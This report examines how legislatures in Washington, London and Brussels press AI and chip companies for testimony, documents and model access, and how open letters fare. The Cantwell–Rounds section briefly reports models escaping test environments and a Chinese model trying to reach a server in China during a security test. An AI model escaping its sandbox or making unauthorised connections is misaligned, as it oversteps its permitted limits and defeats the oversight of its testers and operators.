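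In June 2026 the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a public hearing. Her letter gave him a week's notice and offered him a chance to present Nvidia's views on export controls (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Huang declined and offered legislators a tour of the company's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Warren objected again a month later, when he attended a private dinner with Republican senators, but as a member of the minority she could do little else (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, 2026).

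On 13 November the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, announced his own invitations to Huang and to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. In his letter he cited the committee's jurisdiction over export controls and warned that the committee was ready to "use all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas" (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Huang testified under oath for nearly four hours on 3 December, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than eleven.

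Huang's response changed partly because of who had signed the letter, but also because a scandal had emerged since June. Officials suspected that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Huang had admitted an affair with its former head, whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of Chinese connections. He testified that he had never had any sign of such a link, CBS News reported. The scandal gave Huang far more reason to defend himself in public than he had in June, and it gave Republicans more reason to make him do so.

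At the hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also quoted a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Lutnick had agreed to appear on 10 December but changed his mind, and on 1 December Scott said he was prepared to compel him. Bragg (2026) reported in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* that Scott also demanded that the Commerce Department keep all its records about Nvidia and Megaspeed, and said he would call Lutnick's deputy for export controls, Jeffrey Kessler. Preserving records is a sensible early step in any inquiry, and it would matter even more for AI logs, which a company may routinely delete.

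Under the committee's rules (Congressional Record, 2025), Scott needed either Warren's agreement or a majority vote to issue the subpoena. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, had already said publicly that he would vote for it. The next day Lutnick agreed to testify on 17 December, after negotiations that involved the White House. The committee voted anyway on 3 December, at the end of Huang's hearing, and nobody audibly objected. The motion lets Scott issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

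Oddly, the committee authorised a subpoena against Lutnick, who would be harder to compel than Huang. Trump had defended Lutnick, so the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute him, and the Senate's civil statute doesn't cover a federal official who claims a governmental privilege. Thom Tillis, the Republican who proposed the motion, had a quicker penalty available. He said that Lutnick's reversal had already led to "two more holds for Commerce positions", meaning that senators were delaying the department's nominees. Huang is a private citizen, so a court could order him to testify, but Scott never needed to request an order.

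For a developer, whether a committee has the votes to compel testimony matters more than who sends the request. Hawley, like Scott, is a Republican chairman, though of a subcommittee, and Altman declined his invitation in September, apparently without consequences. On the Banking Committee, Republicans were ready to vote against a member of their own president's cabinet. Scott and Warren have since said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. Democrats take control in January, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026), so Huang may soon find it harder to decline a request from Warren.

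### What the House of Commons can order

Most Commons select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". In practice they invite people first and order them to attend only if they refuse. The committee agrees the order, and the Serjeant at Arms, an officer of the House, can have it delivered. The power has some gaps. A committee can't compel a member of the House of Lords, for example, so Byrne's committee could not have forced Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness in October, to attend.

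In London, the hypothetical developer would receive an order to produce its logs by a set date. If it ignored the order, the committee would report this to the House. The Speaker would decide whether to allow an early debate, and MPs could then refer the case to the Privileges Committee, which investigates possible contempts. That committee would hear the developer's side and report back, and the House would vote on whether to punish the developer.

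The House then has few penalties it could use. It hasn't fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. Parliament never abolished the power to imprison, but lawyers doubt that the House could use it now without breaching the right to a fair trial, since MPs would act as both accuser and judge. That leaves a formal reprimand, called an admonishment.

In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee for its inquiry into disinformation. He still refused after the whole House ordered him to agree to a date. The Privileges Committee found him in contempt in March 2019. The House admonished him in a resolution the following week, and that July he became the Prime Minister's most senior adviser.

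Refusal doesn't always go so well for the witness. In 2011 Rupert and James Murdoch declined to give evidence about phone hacking at one of their newspapers on the date a committee had chosen, but agreed when it issued a summons. Their company was already in serious trouble with the public, advertisers and regulators. A summons is most persuasive when refusing it would make an existing problem worse. That would probably be true for a developer soon after a break-in, but less so six months later.

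In *Select committees and contempts* (2021), the Privileges Committee recommended making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse, but no such law has followed. The courts would decide guilt and set the punishment, so MPs would no longer have to act as judges. This would risk drawing the courts into questioning what happens in Parliament, which British law has prevented since 1689, because a defendant would naturally want a judge to consider whether the committee's request was reasonable. The present arrangement protects Parliament from the courts, but partly by leaving its orders without a penalty.

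Byrne's committee has given Anthropic until 11 December to supply METR's unredacted report in confidence. If the company refuses again, the committee could order it to supply the report, but would risk showing publicly how little such an order can do.

### The Six4Three documents

In November 2018 a Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents. Damian Collins, who chaired the disinformation inquiry, had repeatedly failed to get Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify. Six4Three, a small software company that was suing Facebook in California, held some of Facebook's internal emails. A Californian court had sealed them, so Six4Three couldn't publish them.

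While Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was in London on business, Collins sent the Serjeant at Arms to his hotel with an order to hand over the documents within two hours. When Kramer didn't comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment. He copied the files onto a USB stick and gave it to Collins. Kramer later told the Californian court that he had panicked.

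Collins published about 250 pages of the documents on 5 December. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep access to data about users' friends after cutting off others. Facebook objected that Six4Three had chosen the documents to support its own lawsuit. That was a good reason to read them with caution, but Facebook was not denying that they were real.

The episode shows that the Commons' power still had some practical force in 2018, but it depended on several lucky circumstances. Collins knew that the documents existed and that Kramer had them, and Kramer was in London with access to them on a laptop. Kramer also believed a threat that the House had not carried out for more than a century. A developer's lawyers would know that history and would probably tell its staff not to travel with the logs.

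It was also rather harsh on Kramer, because the committee wasn't investigating him and a foreign court had ordered him to do the opposite. A committee that tried this with an AI company's contractor would have to decide whether getting the logs justified putting the contractor in the same position.

### The European Parliament's committees and badges

The European Parliament's ordinary committees cannot compel a company to give evidence. Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets Parliament set up a temporary committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members (currently 180 of 720) request one. The committee can investigate only alleged breaches of EU law or bad administration in applying it, and not while a court is examining the same facts.

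Even a European Parliament committee of inquiry has weak powers. It still works under rules that Parliament, the Council of the EU (where national governments meet) and the European Commission agreed in 1995. National governments and EU bodies must normally provide documents, with exceptions for secrecy and security, but the committee can only ask a company for them. In 2012 Parliament proposed a regulation that would have let committees of inquiry summon witnesses, backed by penalties in national law. Under the treaty, the regulation needs the consent of both the Council and the Commission, which have never given it. Their reluctance isn't surprising, since they are the institutions a committee of inquiry would most often investigate.

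The inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware ran from 2022 to 2023. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, sent representatives to answer questions, but Poland's government refused to meet the committee, which could only complain about this in its report.

The European Parliament can withdraw the long-term access badges of a company's lobbyists if the company refuses a formal summons to a committee without good reason. It first took a similar step in 2017 against Monsanto, an American maker of weedkiller and seeds. In February 2024 it withdrew 14 badges from Amazon at the request of its employment committee. Amazon had repeatedly declined to appear before members investigating conditions in its warehouses, and had cancelled visits to some of the warehouses. The company said it regretted the decision and had considered one of the hearings one-sided.

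This was more of an inconvenience than a punishment. Amazon's staff could still email members of the European Parliament, meet them outside the buildings and work through trade associations. The decision also did not affect Amazon's access to the Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces many of them.

In Brussels, the developer could refuse to produce its logs, and Parliament couldn't ask a court to compel it. Parliament's employment committee acted against Amazon only after several refusals, so the developer might also keep its access badges for some time. A committee of inquiry couldn't investigate the break-in, but it could examine whether the Commission's AI Office had properly applied the EU AI Act and request whatever the developer had reported to that office. Parliament might get a summary of the incident this way, but it would get the full logs only if the AI Office had obtained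 them and was willing to share them.

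## Open letters and cross-party pressure

An open letter is a published letter, usually with many signatories, that asks for a decision or policy. The recipient can ignore it, but writing one requires no legal power, so legislators can do it even if they lack the votes for a subpoena or their parliament cannot compel companies. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote one about access to Claude Mythos.

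People who sign open letters usually want the recipient to take a specific action, whereas the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 mainly wanted information. Signatures from several parties can reassure a minister who already wants to act that the decision won't start the usual fight, and will embarrass one who doesn't want to act. Signatories can also quote a promise and ask whether the recipient has kept it, which outsiders can then check. A letter also gives journalists an easy story with a number in the headline, so organisers sometimes offer it to one outlet in advance.

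### Who signs

Legislators can claim to speak for voters and may later vote on the subject, while employees can claim to know what is happening inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Fortune (2026) described as a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Presumably no company wants to slow down alone, which would explain why a chief executive would petition the government about the speed of his own industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, had tied the statement to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch.

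Campaigners tend to rely on large numbers of signatures and famous names. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They wanted its development prohibited until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Ministers write open letters mostly to people outside government, as Kendall and Jarvis did when they urged British businesses to improve their security.

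In Britain it can be hard to tell whether a letter comes from legislators or campaigners, because campaign groups often organise the letters that legislators sign. This is not improper, but agreeing to sign in reply to a campaigner's email takes much less effort than drafting a letter and recruiting colleagues, so a signature may not mean that the legislator will do anything else.

### How to tell whether a letter worked

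Organisers of open letters tend to take credit for any step the recipient takes afterwards. The claim is more credible if the recipient had not already planned the step, if no other influential people were asking for it, and if the response came soon after the letter and matched what the signatories wanted.

The Commerce Department eased its restrictions on Anthropic around the deadline in the House members' June letter. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused the change, and the members had asked for reasons for the restrictions rather than an end to them.

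Unusual details are often better evidence of a letter's influence than timing is. The connection is much more plausible when a government adopts an odd definition or a particular measurement that appeared in only one letter than when it adopts a general idea that a dozen groups support.

The table compares four letters, two British and two American.

| Letter | Main request | Signatories | Reply | What followed |
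|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Define "deployment", set dates for safety reports and name outside testers | 63 politicians from more than ten parties | A statement to journalists | Google named some testers and admitted that AISI had received the model late |
| To Andy Burnham, September 2026 | Back a ban on superintelligence and use the G20 to seek an international agreement | More than 70 MPs and peers | The government rejected the bill | Burnham proposed AI principles for the G20, without a ban |
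| To two White House advisers, October 2026 | Strengthen federal standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI | One Democratic and one Republican senator | None public | No clear result yet |
| To the White House AI task force, November 2026 | Launch a national effort to find and fix software flaws with AI | The same two senators | None public | No clear result yet |

### The letter about Google's safety pledge

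At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that included explaining "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Within weeks, Fortune (2025) reported that this also seemed to break a promise Google had made at the White House in 2023.

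Twenty-two days after releasing the model, Google published a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. The card had only a brief section on safety. A longer version followed on 28 April, and according to TIME it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google had explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", although by then it had given the model to all its free users.

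In the letter, published on 29 August, the signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that they picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had similar lapses. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1.

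PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The MPs included all four Greens and all four members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, but only three of the roughly 400 from Labour. Google could see that the letter had support from many parties but little from Labour, which was in government and could change the law.

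Google told TIME and Nolan that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI. It also told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, and that the other outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had previously failed to answer a journalist who asked whether it had shared the model with governments.

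The letter can't have produced the safety reports, since Google had published the detailed one in April and, according to Nolan, a longer one in June. PauseAI UK does deserve some of the credit for Google's admission about AISI, as does the TIME reporter who put the question again. There is no sign that Google planned to make the admission, an earlier press request had failed, and the answer came at the same time as the letter. PauseAI UK (2026) cited the admission in evidence to MPs as proof that voluntary sharing did not get AISI what it needed. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes another source of pressure, a demonstration outside the company's London office over the same broken promise.

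It is debatable whether late access for AISI broke the pledge, because Google had promised to involve independent evaluators before deployment only "as appropriate". Google's silence is harder to defend, because the pledge required it to say who was involved, or that no one was.

Google doesn't appear to have adopted the signatories' definition of deployment or published a timetable for future reports. When it announced Gemini 3 that November, it did say it had given AISI early access, and it named the same three firms as outside assessors. This was close to what the signatories wanted, but it came almost three months later, and AISI presumably wanted earlier access too.

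Even perfect compliance would have left a gap, because a safety report published at launch covers little of what happened while only the company's staff could use the model. One of the models in the July 2026 break-in was an unreleased prototype.

### The letter on a superintelligence ban

ControlAI, a British campaign group, spent more than a year building support in Parliament before it asked for a ban. The effective charity forum analysis *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group started with no parliamentary contacts and had about three people doing outreach to British politicians. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for tighter regulation while Keir Starmer was Prime Minister. By July 2026, more than 125 backed its campaign to recognise superintelligence as a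 threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026).

The group then drafted a bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November. On Fridays these bills go to the back of the queue, and a single MP can usually block one by shouting "object".

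The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and people who broke it could face large fines or prison. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes its definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security by being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Regulators would have to judge whether a system could do this before any damage occurred, which is difficult and presumably why the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors. The purpose clause in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* mentions monitoring and restriction as well as prevention.

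The letter to Burnham followed on 11 September. Its signatories, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, wanted him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Such people help a campaign because they know how governments assess threats, and ministers can't easily call them naive. Many are also free to sign because they no longer want a ministerial post.

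The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which was consistent with its earlier statements. In December 2025 Narayan told an MP that ministers had to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about it (Parallel Parliament). In May 2026 he was still telling MPs that the government favoured regulating AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief), whereas a ban on development would apply much earlier. However, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

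The signatories appeared to do better on the G20, the group for which Burnham intended his four AI principles. He proposed a discussion, though, rather than a treaty or a ban. The letter was probably one influence among several, and not the largest. Burnham announced the principles eleven weeks after it, when he had the report from Byrne's committee and the warning from AISI's directors. Britain also needed something to put on the G20 agenda.

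Sobel argued that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The government responded with a statement rejecting the bill.

ControlAI's other parliamentary work, according to the analysis of its outreach, includes two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs tabled in March 2026 and ControlAI helped to draft. An amendment the group helped to write is easier to attribute to it than a Prime Minister's foreign policy, but neither a debate nor an amendment that Parliament has not adopted obliges the government to act.

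### The Cantwell–Rounds letters

The two American letters had only two signatories, but both held relevant committee posts. Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mike Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity.

On 13 October 2026 they wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They were responding to reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly escaped test environments. According to a summary published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they wanted more money and expertise for the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration had by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).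 They also wanted the national laboratories to test advanced models, alongside qualified outside testers.

The outside testing would address a weakness in investigations that depend on a company's invitation. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, had told Congress that his organisation investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation and under non-disclosure agreements. A federal tester would not need to worry about being invited back, but it would still need the company's cooperation because federal testing was voluntary.

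The November letter, addressed to Clayton alone, was more urgent and more practical. The senators cited a wave of data breaches in Japan and flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use. They also mentioned American banks that could not always tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account was working for the customer. Finally, they described a Chinese model that had tried to connect to a server in China during a security test, although they acknowledged that this did not prove malice.

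In a letter, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) asked the task force to launch a "grand challenge", a programme in which government, industry and researchers would use AI to repair widely used software. The programme would have to show that defenders could "cut the time from discovery of a critical vulnerability to effective protection". NIST would develop ways to measure how fast and reliable the repairs were. It would also write security standards for the AI agents doing the work, because an agent that can repair a program can also damage it. The senators set no budget or deadline, and left the task force to decide on milestones and on which agency would do what.

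The letter's timing helped publicise it. In *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*, Cirrone (2026) connected it to a run of outages at banks, airlines and technology companies. Clayton said organisations were taking systems offline to patch flaws that AI scanners had found, and some systems were not coming back as expected. He called it "just an upgrade in patching", but the senators had warned that patching connected systems could disrupt essential services.

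Clayton gave that interview on 17 November, the date of the letter, and had already been speaking in favour of using AI to find and repair flaws. Greig and Smalley (2026) noted the next day, in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, that he had not commented on the letter. If his task force now announces such a programme, it will be hard to argue that the senators changed his mind.

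In May, the Republican Bob Latta, the Democrat Doris Matsui and 33 other House members had already urged the National Cyber Director to plan with industry for a surge in AI-discovered flaws, according to Capitol Releases' *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*. The letter, which Latta's office published, argued more broadly that federal agencies had to be able to recognise new AI capabilities and respond quickly. The senators credited the grand challenge partly to Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

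The same is largely true of the October requests. At a hearing, Cantwell had already called for federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). In February she had co-sponsored a bill on AI standards, the US Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), with two Republicans and another Democrat. In June the administration had ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and Johnson reported that it had since agreed a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

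The general idea of using AI for defence was already widespread, so the best evidence that the November letter had an effect would be a federal programme in which NIST measured success by the time from discovery to protection.

### Research on legislators' letters

Political scientists have used freedom-of-information requests to collect agencies' records of contacts from members of Congress. These records cover all kinds of correspondence, most of it private, so they are only indirect evidence about open letters. But they include the many letters that achieved nothing, which organisers tend not to mention.

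Kenneth Lowande's *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (2018) uses the correspondence logs of 16 federal agencies to test whether legislators contact agencies more when they disagree with them politically. It compares contacts before and after the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, which shifted the politics of every agency at once. Disagreement had a negligible effect, and committee positions and local interests explained much more. This fits Cantwell and Rounds, who both work on related subjects in committee, and suggests that letters like theirs are less partisan than the ones that get the most attention.

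A later article by Lowande, *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019), examines how agencies treat letters from legislators, using more than 24,000 requests to 13 agencies from 2007 to 2017. Agencies gave priority to policy requests from members of the majority party. They became less responsive to Congress overall when presidents placed more political appointees in them, especially to legislators outside the president's party. By that measure, Rounds's signature counted for more than Cantwell's in 2026, because he belonged to both the Senate majority and the president's party.

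Devin Judge-Lord, Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer assembled a much larger collection for *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity*, with roughly 600,000 requests to nearly every federal agency between 2007 and 2020. Most were for help with individual constituents' problems, such as a delayed benefit. When legislators gained power, for instance by becoming a committee chair, they did more policy work without cutting back on help for constituents, probably because they had more staff and experience. A technical letter about AI takes time to write well, so legislators with larger staffs have an advantage in writing one.

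None of this shows that letters change policy, since an agency can give a letter priority and still refuse the request. *Legislators as Lobbyists* (Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, 2019) comes closer. It found that the Labor Department was more likely to decide in favour of workers seeking help after losing jobs to foreign trade when legislators had intervened for them. But those were individual cases under an existing programme, which an official could approve alone. Creating a national cyber-defence programme would require money and agreement between several agencies, so a letter is probably much less effective there.

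### Does cross-party support help?

ControlAI's campaign offers some support for the common complaint that politicians from different parties can agree only on something vague. More than 125 parliamentarians called superintelligence a security threat, but just over 70 backed a specific ban when ControlAI later asked them to. The comparison isn't perfect, because ControlAI had been collecting names for the broader statement for much longer, and some parliamentarians may not have answered the second email.

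The Google letter, by contrast, had signatories from more parties than any of the others, and its three requests were precise enough for anyone to check. Google had already signed a document saying what it would do, so Conservatives and Greens could agree that it should keep its word without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Campaigners who want broad support for specific requests should probably start by looking for a commitment that a company has broken.

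It isn't clear that letters from one party do any better. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, released a letter about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained to the department in August that the centre was still not publishing its results. The two evidently agreed, but neither had got what he wanted by writing separately. The five Democratic senators who wrote that month about the June restrictions wanted "a clear public framework" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). By October the administration had a framework for testing frontier models but had not published it.

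Cross-party support helps mostly when it includes someone the recipient needs. Three Labour MPs were not enough to make Google worry about a new law, and 15 former ministers could not give Burnham a majority. Rounds, by contrast, belongs to a party whose votes the White House relies on. Cantwell will probably become chair of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January, and she could then ask NIST's director about the same proposals at a hearing.

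## The European Parliament and access to Claude Mythos

In May 2026, thirty members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the European Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, get access to Claude Mythos. By September, ENISA was testing the model. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because the Commission was already talking to Anthropic, OpenAI was offering Europe a rival model, and Anthropic was about to give access to some 150 more organisations.

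### The letter and the debate of 6 May

No EU institution received Mythos Preview when Anthropic began sharing it in April. AISI had tested the model, and the largest American banks could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. European banks had no access, although many depend on ageing software. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had spent weeks asking for access.

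The thirty MEPs came from six of Parliament's eight political groups. They addressed their letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wanted access for ENISA and a plan to mitigate the risks. They warned that the EU's cyber-security rules were not ready for a new generation of AI hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But Virkkunen did not have the model herself, and her officials were already asking Anthropic for it, so the most the MEPs could expect was that she would push harder.

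On 6 May Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection debated the cyber risks of models like Mythos. The committee had invited Anthropic, which declined, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice" (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Nobody has published how short the notice was, so it is difficult to judge whether that was the real reason. Byrne's committee in London later gave four companies three weeks' notice, and all four sent someone.

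The MEPs had to question officials instead. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told them her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access to Mythos. She also said the office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Since her staff had not used it, that analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic, AISI and others had published.

Hans de Vries of ENISA was calmer, expecting a few painful years but no "doomsday". He pointed out that companies were already repairing their software with weaker models. His general outlook was reassuring, but MEPs still didn't know which flaws Mythos could find in European systems, and ENISA had no way to check.

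### What the political groups wanted

The full Parliament debated the subject on 19 May at the request of Renew Europe, the liberal group. Renew's press statement, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), described Europe as "a digital colony". Much of the debate was about Europe's dependence on foreign technology, of which Mythos was the latest example.

Many MEPs argued that EU law was inadequate, but they pointed to different gaps. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported that at the committee debate José Cepeda, from the centre-left S&D group, objected that the EU AI Act does not cover military systems. Leïla Chaibi of The Left doubted that the rules could deal with open-weight models of similar ability to Mythos, which might appear within 6 to 12 months, including in China. Access to Mythos would help with this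 only by giving defenders some practice.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of Renew, thought most of the risk came from old software that companies had never replaced. He wanted the Commission to tell them clearly how to get rid of it. At the plenary he also called for a certification scheme for AI security tools and for ENISA to become a task force on AI and cyber security. His suggestion about old software was probably the most useful in either debate, because it would help against any attacker, whatever model they used.

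The Commission maintained that existing law was sufficient once governments and companies had implemented it. Virkkunen told the plenary that the EU already had the legal framework and tools it needed, though she was prepared to consider more (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026)). Few MEPs defended this position. Christel Schaldemose of the S&D came closest in the committee, where she asked for the Cyber Resilience Act to apply earlier. The act requires makers of connected products to build in security.

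Her request points to the main weakness in the Commission's argument, which is that the act's main requirements do not apply until December 2027, 19 months after the debate. Soon after the debate, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within a year. A second law, the NIS2 directive on the security of important services, required each member state to pass its own version. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the committee that "very few" had yet to do so. LaCasse cited an industry count that 21 of the 27 countries had passed one, leaving six.

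Spanou had a better point when she urged MEPs not to forget basic precautions. The NCSC's findings on the autumn attacks later supported her advice, although they provide little evidence about attacks by a model as capable as Mythos.

The most widely supported idea was that Europe needed its own models. Brando Benifei of the S&D wanted "equivalent firepower", and Alessandro Ciriani of the conservative ECR called for advanced European models, cloud services and computing power. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens proposed a European "AI defence shield" that would use technology from companies like the French developer Mistral. Chaibi wanted investment in Mistral, and Milan Uhrík of the far-right ESN called for investment in European companies.

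Groothuis gave Europe "a few months at most" to build its own systems, but Schaefer reported that European developers were far behind American ones in both their models and the money they could raise for data centres. No developer that far behind could realistically meet the deadline. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, preferred to spend the money on protecting infrastructure, testing its security and running exercises. Her plan was less ambitious but would have some effect before the next model was released.

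Markéta Gregorová of the Greens wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". This is in tension with independence from American technology, since an agency that relies on Mythos to find its security flaws depends on Anthropic to keep supplying the model. Sandro Gozi of Renew argued that Europe must have access to such technology but could not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. Access and independence are compatible if the access is temporary, though temporary arrangements with a good supplier tend to last.

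### From OpenAI's offer to Anthropic's

OpenAI's offer to share GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission became public on 11 May, five days after the committee debate. The offer also included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who handles OpenAI's relations with governments, had written to the Commission and was contacting member states. According to Schaefer, OpenAI was already sharing the model, but according to LaCasse, the two sides were still in talks.

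Osborne said that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", an apparent reference to Anthropic, which he did not name. That day the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but that its discussions with Anthropic and Osborne's company were at different stages.

Anthropic was not entirely free to match the offer. Schaefer reported that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos at the time on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of Renew, argued that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested a less political reason, that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy, and that AISI had a record of such work while the AI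 Office did not. This is plausible, but the AI Office will have trouble building such a record if developers do not give it access to their models.

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that use Mythos to find flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the news on Monday 1 June. Anthropic announced Glasswing's wider expansion the next day.

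Before ENISA could use the model, the EU had to set up a secure way to access it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. An ENISA source still described the access as unconfirmed (Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. These discussions were reasonable because if ENISA searches European software with a model on an American company's servers, the company could end up holding a list of unrepaired flaws in that software.

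The American restrictions on Anthropic's models interrupted the process in June. On 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, the Commission acknowledged that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to "intensify" the talks (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

### The hearing of 14 July

Anthropic did attend the internal market committee's next hearing on the subject. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who had joined in April. He described himself as a technical expert, not a policy specialist, and MEPs complained that he might be unable to answer their policy questions. He also appeared to be reading his answers, which led to questions about whether an AI had written them, according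 to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*.

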